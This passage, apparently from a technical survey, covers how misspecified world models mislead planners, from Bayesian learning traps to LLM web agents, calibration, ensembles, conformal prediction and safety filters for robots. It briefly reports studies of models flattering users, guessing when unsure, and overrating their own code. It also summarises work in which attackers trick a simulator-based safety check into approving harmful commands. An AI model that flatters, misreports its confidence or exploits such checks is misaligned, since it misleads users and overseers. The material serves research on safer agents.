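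An equilibrium of this kind exists in every finite problem that meets some mild conditions. If an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium, provided that the agent is impatient enough or expects to learn nothing more. But behaviour may not settle, and the agent may never reach a given equilibrium. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, give a way to calculate a smoothed version of these equilibria, which could let designers look for bad ones in advance. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to language models and argue that a model's flattery of users can be a stable outcome of this kind.

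### A correct model can get stuck too

Misspecification isn't the only way for a false belief to last. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, proved in December that a Bayesian learner with a correct model generally fails to find the truth if it chooses its own data. They study an outcome

y = α + βx + noise,

where x is the learner's action, such as an advertising budget, and y is the result, such as sales. The learner has to estimate both α and β.

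Suppose sales average 1 + 2x and a budget of x costs x²/2. An advertiser who knew this would set x = 2 and make an average profit of 3. Another advertiser believes that sales average 2 + x, and so sets x = 1. Sales then average 3, exactly as this advertiser expects. The average profit is only 2.5, but the advertiser cannot discover the mistake from results at x = 1, however many there are.

One might expect small changes in the budget to reveal it eventually. The precision of the estimate of β depends on

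Σ (x_t − x̄)²,

the total squared variation in past actions around their average x̄. As the advertiser's beliefs settle, the budget changes less and less, and this sum stops growing before the data can correct the error. Kaji and colleagues prove that the estimate of β then converges to a wrong value with probability one, for almost every true α and β that meets their conditions. The main conditions are that the action varies smoothly with the learner's beliefs, and that it responds to changes in those beliefs that leave the predicted outcome at the current action unchanged. The result covers automated systems, including AI agents, that maximise the expected payoff of each decision separately.

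The theorem doesn't cover every rule. A learner that adjusts x to hold the predicted outcome at a fixed target may well find the truth. The theorem also assumes that the action depends only on current beliefs, so it doesn't apply to an advertiser who keeps varying the budget at random. That advertiser could learn both numbers. But Esponda and Pouzo point out that when the model is misspecified, an agent's beliefs can stay wrong, and keep depending on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

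### How much damage does a small error do?

The single slip rate is far from the true rate on wet days. For linear models, whether small errors everywhere lead to only slightly worse decisions depends on how many features the model uses.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every state and action is described by d numerical features, and that a weighted sum of these features predicts the value of every policy to within δ. It shows that for some tasks lasting H steps, once δ reaches the order of √(H/d), the number of trials a learner needs grows exponentially with H, even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities and lacks only the rewards.

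The hard case is a tree of left-or-right choices with a reward of 1 at one end point and 0 at all the others. After 19 choices there are 524,288 end points. Suppose each end point has a random feature vector of length 1. With enough features, any two vectors are almost perpendicular, so a linear model that uses the winning end point's features as its weights gives 1 for that end point and nearly 0 for the rest. By a bound in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019), about 10,500 features are enough to make this model accurate to within 0.1 everywhere. So a good linear model exists, but finding its weights requires finding the reward first, which takes about 262,000 attempts on average in the worst case.

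Lattimore and colleagues showed that the task becomes manageable if the learner accepts a larger error. In a problem with a single decision, let ε be the largest error of the best linear model. By testing only about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen actions, a learner can find one whose value is within roughly

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, this means about 630 tests and a loss of at most 0.30, even if there are millions of actions. The factor √d arises because the learner fits its weights to the tested actions and extrapolates to the others. Small errors in the tests can all push the prediction for some untested action in the same direction.

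With many steps, the guaranteed loss is of the order of

ε√d / (1 − γ)².

The extra factor reflects how errors grow with the horizon. For 100 features, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 10, which is the highest value any policy could have, so the formula provides no guarantee.

Ordinary prediction avoids this multiplication. If the test cases come from the same source as the training data, the average squared error is of the order of d/n + ε², where d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. The number of features therefore matters less as n grows. This does not hold for a planner, because it favours actions whose value the model overestimates.

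The damage stays small if ε is small compared with 1/√d, or if the model is accurate in a stricter sense. Du and colleagues' lower bound for learned transition models allows an error of δ in the probability of each next state, and many such errors can add up. If their sum, measured by total variation distance, is small, known algorithms can learn efficiently despite them.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that √d is often too pessimistic. It studies kernel methods, which estimate an option's value from the results of similar options. These methods can have infinitely many features, so an "effective dimension" replaces d. When the options lie along a line and the kernel gives steadily less weight to finer detail, a logarithm replaces the square root. In one such case, with an effective dimension of about 15,700, the old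 factor is 125 and the new one is under 20, apart from a constant. Errors do less harm in these settings because a mistake about one region barely affects predictions elsewhere. The result requires a particular mathematical structure that periodic versions of the common kernels have, but standard versions may not.

Maran and Szepesvári removed the extra factor from the misspecification term, up to logarithms and under further conditions, for a learner that chooses its options one after another. The learner still loses about ε per decision, no matter how much data it collects.

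Designers also rarely know ε. According to *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), a learner that has to identify every near-best option does no better with a linear model than by treating the options as unrelated, unless an upper limit on the model's error is known. Keeping total losses low doesn't require knowing ε. Dylan Foster and colleagues found a method for this in 2020, and *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends such guarantees to situations that follow one another as a Markov chain. But the guaranteed loss still contains ε√d, so its size can't be calculated without an upper limit on ε. The model's own error bars can't supply that limit. On the ramp they are 0.3 points wide, while the model's error on wet days is 45 points.

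## Do language-model agents make the same mistakes?

In most of the systems described so far, the world model and the planner are separate parts. A software agent built on a language model can use one network for both. The network proposes an action, predicts the action's effect and evaluates whether the result would help. If its training data contained wrong information about a website, the error can affect all three steps.

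A language model can act as an explicit world model when the agent's software prompts it to predict what an action would do before the agent acts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls the usual pattern propose–simulate–score. A language model can also act as an implicit world model. To predict the next word of a text about a city, it has to capture something about the city's streets, and an agent relies on that information even without prompting the model for a simulation.

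### An agent that imagines web pages

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, an agent that simulates its actions on websites before choosing one. At each step, a language model uses a screenshot to list promising actions, then drops the irrelevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes in words how each remaining action would change the page and rates each predicted result as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong). The agent averages the ratings over several simulations, carries out the action with the highest average and repeats the process on the real page that results.

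Simulation raised the success rate on all three tests:

| Test | Tasks | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% |

Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but together they raise the number of successes from 88 to 118 in 437 tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. Asking GPT-4o to rate the actions without imagining their results produced a much smaller gain.

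The gain depended on the quality of the world model. When a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, made the predictions, the agent did slightly worse on two of the tests than with no simulation. After training on 3.1 million web interactions, the same model did nearly as well as GPT-4o.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. At two or three steps, it still beat the agent without simulation, but by less. Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to imagine follow-up actions that suited the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. This made every plan seem to be going fairly well, much as video models show failed grasps succeeding. The optimizer's curse can also have a larger effect when ratings barely differ.

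### When the simulation makes an agent worse

*Dual-Frontier* measured what happens when an agent always follows its world model. In three tests, agents had to call the right software function with the right settings. Without a world model, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63% of the time and one based on Qwen3-8B 74%. When they always followed the world model, both success rates fell to 51%. Most of the decline came from one test, where success dropped from 69% to 23% for Llama and from 76% to 22% for Qwen.

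Both agents reached about 92% when they followed the advice only if the predicted gain exceeded an upper limit on the model's likely error. That limit has to be based on evidence about the model's past errors, which an agent doesn't use if it always follows the advice.

Even an exact world model may not help an agent. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try out actions, such as pushing a box in a puzzle game, in a perfect copy of their environment before acting. Most did worse on average with the copy than without it, and only the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some models ran simulations in fewer than 1% of cases. Others misread the results or overrode them with their own reasoning. Better predictions therefore improve an agent's decisions only if the agent can also recognize when it needs them and interpret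 them correctly.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the implicit kind of world model. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". The networks never received the map itself, which had 4,580 intersections.

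A network trained on shortest routes seemed to have learned the map. Nearly all the next turns it chose were legal, and it found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

However, legal next moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a move would be legal unless the column was full. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

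Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. Suppose two partial routes, s₁ and s₂, have reached the same intersection and are heading for the same destination. If L(s) is the set of continuations that the network treats as possible after s, a coherent map requires

L(s₁) = L(s₂).

On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

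They then forced the networks to take detours, by sometimes replacing the chosen turn with a random legal one. These are the shares of trips that still followed real streets to the destination:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would include one. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

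The failure resembles a planner's failure outside its training data. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the network trained on them had no examples of how to recover from one, whereas random walks contain many. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a third network with as many parameters as the random-walk network, trained on shortest routes under varying traffic, also failed.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the maps that the networks' directions implied. The maps included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Even the random-walk network, which handled detours well, had such a map. An incoherent map is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that plans based on it will fail.

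The network's design also affects how coherent the map becomes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment and found that adding layers improved performance substantially, while making the layers wider hardly helped.

### Orbits without gravity

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, which should follow Newton's law,

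F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the network's predictions for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

Good forecasts of what happens without intervention don't show that a model can predict the effects of actions. For example, a model can forecast a planet's orbit without representing the force of gravity, because the planet keeps following the same curve. To plan when to fire a spacecraft's engine, the model needs to represent that force, because firing the engine changes the spacecraft's path.

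The failure isn't inherent in transformers. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) represented positions as continuous numbers instead of thousands of separate symbols, added noise to the training inputs, and let the network use only the most recent positions. With these changes, the network learned to represent forces. When it was given a longer history, it instead fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit.

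Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in five solar systems and a few of the force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to infer that too.

### What newer models can do

More recent models are much better at planning when given the rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared them with a prize-winning planning program on problems from eight domains. The strongest models matched or beat it, and some of their valid plans were several hundred steps long. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), GPT-5 reached its destination every time on a medium-sized, partly visible grid. Most of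 the open models still bumped into obstacles.

These results overturn older claims that language models can't plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for example, that GPT-4 invented routes and went round in circles. But planning problems of this kind come with a complete list of what each action does, so they test search, not the accuracy of a learned world model. An agent on an unfamiliar website or computer has no such list and must predict how the site or computer will respond. Even the best models in the *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests did this only moderately well.

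### Forecasting their own success

An agent with an imperfect world model could still be safe if it recognised which of its plans were likely to fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance that it would work:

| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three quarters of the way through | Forecast after the code was finished |
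|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasts fell as the work went on, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. When the copy reviewed the finished code, its confidence rose again. Kaddour and colleagues suggest this happened because the code looked plausible. In one case, a reviewer gave a faulty change an 82% chance of success, up from an estimate of 45% before the work began.

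Forecasts that are too high on average are easy to correct. Kaddour and colleagues cut the GPT model's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1 by rescaling its forecasts. But rescaling doesn't help to tell good code from bad. The GPT reviewer gave a randomly chosen successful task a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one 58% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The figure was 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini.

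A signal this weak does little to help an agent decide when to abandon a task. Suppose the GPT model's forecasts for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. If the agent abandoned the half of its tasks with the lowest forecasts, its success rate on the rest would rise only from 35% to about 40%.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a forecast reduced overconfidence. For Claude and Gemini, it also seemed to lower forecasts more for faulty code than for working code, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. The instruction raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

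Training may work better than instructions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that state their confidence at every step and learn from whether the whole task succeeds. The training method already makes several attempts at each task, so collecting these outcomes takes no extra attempts. According to the paper, in several environments a weak agent's confidence reliably predicted success or failure early in the task after this training. Kaddour and colleagues' three models had no such training and are now several generations old, so current agents may do better.

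### How often models guess

An agent also needs to recognise when it lacks a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The scoring penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined),

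or how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer.

In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely among leading models. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the model covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's figures from late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later rise to 59% may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy.

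A high guess rate can go with few wrong answers. A model that can answer 90% of the questions and guesses on 59% of the rest gets 5.9% of all questions wrong, while one that can answer 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest gets 6.6% wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so its guess rate alone makes it look less reliable than it is.

Guessing is dangerous for an agent when later steps depend on the guess, as when it guesses the name of a folder to delete. But the test measures recall of facts, which an agent can often look up. It doesn't measure how well a model predicts what an action would do or whether a plan will work. A model could decline to guess a historical date and still be overconfident about its own code, or the reverse.

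The right amount of guessing also differs between the two settings. Artificial Analysis notes that attempts that might not work can be useful in programming. If a test catches a wrong attempt, the agent may lose only a few seconds, so an agent that refused to try anything uncertain would get less done.

### A simulator that approves harmful commands

Some developers propose using a separate world model as a safety check. The model predicts what a command would do, and the agent runs the command only if the predicted result looks harmless. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this check can mislead an agent into taking harmful actions.

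In the paper's opening example, a script has to delete leftover files from a project folder, which it finds through a setting that many automated build systems provide. The world model predicts a harmless clean-up, but the setting is missing on the agent's computer, so the command deletes essential system programs. The prediction would have been right on a machine that had the setting, just as a 2% slip rate may be right for a dry ramp.

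A single prediction can also leave out other possible outcomes. If a command does damage on one run in ten, an agent whose model predicts only the most likely result will approve it every time. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulation had the same flaw at low temperature, when its monsters never fired.

Attackers can cause such errors deliberately, with a success rate of up to 95% in Imgrund and colleagues' tests. The researchers think some of the risk is unavoidable, because an approximate simulator can never contain every detail of the real computer. A simulated check is therefore most dangerous when it replaces other precautions, such as backups or limits on what the agent may delete.

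### Checking, asking and undoing

Like other planners, language-model agents choose among imagined results that may be wrong, and they do worse when they imagine further ahead. But software gives them ways to recover that a robot on a slippery ramp doesn't have. The agent in the *False Prophets* example could have printed the setting before using it. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and restore the previous version.

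Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without any checks, it completes the task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it can detect every error, undo it and try once more with the same chance of success, it completes the task 95% of the time. If its checks miss half the errors, it completes the task 59% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could hardly tell correct code from incorrect code, so running the code is a much better check than asking another copy of the model whether it looks right. The second attempt also has to be independent of the first, because an agent that misunderstands the task may repeat its mistake.

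Gu and colleagues point out that an agent can't always undo its actions, and that a single shopping site offers many irreversible ones, such as submitting an order. They compared WebDreamer with an agent that tried out actions for real, but could do so only on VisualWebArena, where the websites can be reset. That agent succeeded on 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer, but took four to five times as long. On a live website, simulation may be the only way for an agent to explore what an order would do before placing it.

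An agent can also ask a person. If it asks only when its confidence is low, it will miss many cases in which it is confidently wrong. A fixed rule, such as asking before every payment or deletion, doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, but it interrupts people even when the plan is sound.

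## Can a model warn the planner that it may be wrong?

The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could hardly tell which of their code was good. A robot's world model is easier to check, because later observations show how far off each prediction was. Researchers estimate how uncertain these predictions are by comparing several models, by testing predictions on data the model hasn't seen, or by measuring errors while the robot acts.

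### Comparing several models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, planned with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task. From N recorded transitions they drew N at random with replacement, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and trained a network on the result. They repeated this until they had B = 5 networks. Each network b predicts a mean μ_b and a variance σ_b² for every number in the next state, and the total variance of the combined forecast is

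(1/B) Σ σ_b² + Var(μ_b).

The first term estimates uncertainty due to chance, and the second, the networks' disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. A single network's variance can't replace the disagreement, because that variance is arbitrary on inputs unlike the training data. Training networks to fit the same data does little to make them agree far from that data, so their disagreement tends to grow there.

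To score a sequence of actions, the planner starts many simulated copies of the present state, assigns each copy to a network and averages the rewards. On a simulated running task, this method needed about an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that uses no world model. But averaging over the networks doesn't make a planner more cautious, as the ramp example showed, so later methods subtract the networks' disagreement from the reward.

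### When the models agree and are wrong

Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the ramp five times without slipping, although the true slip rate is 30%. If five models each estimate the rate by counting slips in a random redraw of those crossings, they will all give the same estimate, zero, because no redraw can contain a slip.

More generally, each model's prediction can be written as

f_b = truth + c + e_b,

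where c is the error that all the models share and e_b is the model's own. Disagreement measures how much e_b varies. It contains no trace of c, and adding more networks doesn't change that. The shared part comes from whatever the models have in common, such as a record without failures, a missing moisture sensor or a design that allows only one slip rate for all weather.

The same problem affects other kinds of cross-checking. Wang and colleagues warn that when one network both predicts the future and scores the actions, the predictions and scores can fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, says that cameras, depth sensors and touch sensors may share a clock, a calibration procedure or training data, so their agreement isn't automatically independent evidence.

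Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that ensemble disagreement can also fail to reveal errors in the kind of latent model that Dreamer uses. They trained agents on four simulated movement tasks, five times each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They then had the model predict 50 steps ahead and ran the same actions in the simulator. The predicted body positions drifted further and further from the simulated ones. Yet the five networks' disagreement stayed low in rollouts that began in familiar states. In rollouts that began in unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same level. The model also overestimated the rewards.

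Berger and colleagues think that the rollouts drift towards latent states that were common in training. The networks then agree about the next step because the imagined state is familiar, even though the real robot would be in a different state. For example, a rollout might start on an unfamiliar wet ramp and after a few steps continue as if the ramp were dry. A trained agent also seems to do well in the familiar states, which would explain the inflated rewards.

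The evidence for this drift is mostly visual, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement there was high, so some fall towards the average was to be expected. That can't explain why disagreement stayed flat in the other rollouts while the errors grew. For comparison, they examined a model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high, as it should be when predictions are unreliable.

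### Correcting the stated probabilities

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its stated probabilities. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the designers train the model on part of the recorded data and hold back the rest. For each held-back transition, they record the percentile of the model's forecast at which the real outcome fell. If 25% of outcomes fell below the model's 10th percentile, they relabel that point as the 25th. They fit a curve that makes this correction at every percentile and apply it to all later forecasts.

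Malik and colleagues tested the method on ordering perishable goods, using sales data for 100 popular products from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each spoiled unit and each unit of unmet demand added to the planner's penalty. With the original forecasts, the planner ordered too little. Recalibration raised waste from 3,148 units to 7,466 but cut unmet demand from 17,358 to 9,327, so the total penalty fell by 18%.

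A smaller correction may not help. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners steering around pedestrians succeeded more often when the calibration error was close to zero, but that modest reductions in the error brought no noticeable improvement. Similarly, in the ramp example, a better estimate changes the decision only if it crosses the 20% threshold.

### Right on average, wrong on the chosen plan

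Malik and colleagues also prove that a model gives the correct value for a policy if it is calibrated over the states and actions that policy visits. Data from an earlier policy can't establish that calibration, and anyone who ran the new policy long enough to check it would already have measured the policy's value.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 ramps a slip rate of 2% each. Of these, 950 are gentle and 50 are steep. The steep ones are shorter, and the model takes no account of the slope when it estimates slipping:

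| | 950 gentle ramps | 50 steep ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Stated slip rate | 2% | 2% |
| True slip rate | 0.5% | 30.5% |
| Time without a slip | 10 min | 8 min |
| Predicted average time | 11.0 min | 9.0 min |
| True average time | 10.3 min | 23.9 min |

If the robot crossed every ramp 20 times, it would slip about 400 times in 20,000 crossings, or 2%, so the model passes the test. But a planner that minimises predicted time takes a steep ramp wherever there is one, and 30.5% of its crossings end in a slip. It would do better to use the corridor, which takes 20 minutes.

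With Y = 1 for a slip and p̂ for the forecast, as before, the planner needs

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p, the planner chose this ramp) = p,

which is a much stronger condition than ordinary calibration. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that acting on a calibrated forecast is generally optimal only on average, over all the cases that receive the same forecast. For a robot that knows nothing about a ramp except the 2%, treating the risk as 2% is the best it can do. This planner also uses the length of the ramp, which carries information about slipping that the forecast leaves out.

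One remedy is to collect data on the situations that the planner's choices lead to. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, keeps refining the model on these situations and also adds staged failures to the training data. In the ramp example, 100 crossings of the chosen ramps would produce about 30 slips instead of the expected two. Once the model was corrected, the planner would switch to other ramps, so testing has to continue after each correction.

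Designers can also check whether the planner's preferred action leads by more than the model's likely error could explain. If every estimate could be off by as much as ε, a lead of up to 2ε between two actions doesn't show which is better. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) treats such actions as contended, and separately flags predicted gains that can't be certified from the training data. The check depends on having the right ε. In the original example, the robot's model predicted that the ramp would be 9 minutes faster than the corridor. With ε set at 4 minutes, that lead would pass because it is more than 8 minutes, even though the forecast for the ramp was 14 minutes too low.

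### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The basic version has four steps:

1. Set aside n cases that the model hasn't trained on.
2. For each case, calculate the error, |actual − predicted|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
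4. For a new case, give the interval from predicted − q to predicted + q.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than q at least 90% of the time. This works for any model, though the intervals are wide if the model is poor.

Exchangeability is the condition that the new case is like the calibration cases, in the sense that shuffling it in with them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A worn coating on the ramp violates this condition, and so does a planner that picks the new case because its prediction looks good. Suppose test crossings have measured the slip rates of the 1,000 ramps. The error is 1.5 percentage points for 950 of them and 28.5 points for the steep 50, so a 90% interval runs from 0.5% to 3.5%. That interval contains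 the true rate for 95% of the ramps, which exceeds the 90% target, but it misses every steep one.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods for classifiers on data that differed from the training data. Recalibrating on held-out data didn't make the uncertainty estimates reliable enough, and ensembles, which average several models, did better. But classifiers don't choose their own test cases as a planner does, and the results of Berger and colleagues suggest that the advantage of ensembles may not carry over to long rollouts.

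### Video models that estimate their own errors

An ensemble of video models usually takes too much computation, because each one has billions of parameters. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network that takes the video model's internal features as input. For each small patch of each frame, it estimates the probability that the error is below a set limit. These estimates are shown as a heat map over the video. In one example, a green object appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the map marked it as unreliable.

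On recordings of a robot arm, the probabilities were well calibrated but only weakly distinguished accurate patches from inaccurate ones. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.373 for one version and −0.172 for a more flexible one, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. When most patches are accurate, a network that gives nearly all of them the same high confidence can be well calibrated even though its confidence scores don't distinguish the inaccurate ones.

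Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real trajectories under unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting, extra clutter or a towel on the gripper. In the examples they show, the heat maps still highlighted the faulty regions. But their theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training. A planner would also still have to work out which of the doubtful patches matter for its decision.

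Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reported a much stronger relation. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals that need no extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image and measures how far the new latent state is from the original. The second measures how much the prediction keeps changing during the steps that generate it. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. All three rise with motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality.

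Part of that figure may reflect differences between easy and hard tasks, but a planner has to compare plans within one task. The sequences also came from tasks in the training set. The first signal did respond to new environments, though. It averaged 3.9 on ten unseen tasks before the model trained on them and between 1.0 and 1.5 afterwards.

The signals can also guide data collection, even when they come too late to prevent an accident. Hansen and Wang had the robot seek out situations where the first signal was high, and trained the model on 50 such trajectories per task. The planner's average score on the unseen tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 after training on trajectories from experts or human players and 0.23 after training on random behaviour. With three test episodes per task, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

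### Measuring the error while the robot acts

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) bases its warning directly on the world model's errors. It builds on a safety filter, a program that monitors a robot and can replace its next action. The filter uses a safety value V(z), which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from latent state z if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A negative value means that, according to the model, the robot can't avoid failure. If the value of the predicted next state is above a threshold, the robot carries out its planned action. Otherwise, a separate safety policy takes over. The filter learns V inside the world model, so V will be too high if the model's predictions are too optimistic.

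At each step, Cao and Bansal compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder infers from the new camera image. The distance between them is the error for that step. From the errors so far they calculate a radius q, and they replace the safety value of the next predicted state with the lowest value within that radius:

V̄ = min V(z′) over all z′ with ‖z′ − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

When predictions have been accurate, q is small and V̄ is close to V. As errors grow, the filter searches a wider area for danger and takes over earlier.

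The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for changing conditions. It sets q so that a share α_t of the past errors would exceed it, and after each step it updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss),

where α is the target share of misses, λ is a step size, and miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded q and 0 if it didn't. Every miss lowers α_t and so widens the next radius. An upper limit, which Cao and Bansal set from separate calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense.

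Their first test used a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the model on 1,500 trajectories and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe, an earlier filter that relies on ensemble disagreement, gave no alarm before the car crashed because disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside. ACoFi, which compares the safety value with a target computed from the same model, also failed to detect the change. The prediction error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away.

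The ensemble's failure makes sense, because disagreement among its models rises when situations or actions are unfamiliar. Here the situations were familiar but now led to different outcomes, as when the coating wears off a ramp.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When conditions matched the training data, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. After Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the model or delayed its images, the new filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures then, but it treated so many states as dangerous that the arm often stalled and didn't finish.

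Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each filter in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out, both the new filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failures, as expected if disagreement responds to unfamiliar actions. When the camera images were ten steps old, the new filter rescued twice as many failures as the best of the others. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the arm's limit of 67.

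The statistical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings for the real arm, it is that, with 75% probability, the error exceeds the radius on at most 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, or 56% for ten seconds of movement. The guarantee covers errors in the latent state, not accidents, and it assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene.

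### How late the correction comes

Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive, since the filter can respond to an error only after it occurs. With their settings, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, so five misses in a row bring it from 0.2 to zero, where the radius is at its upper limit. At 15 steps a second, that takes a third of a second. The radius usually begins to grow sooner, because large errors enter the record immediately.

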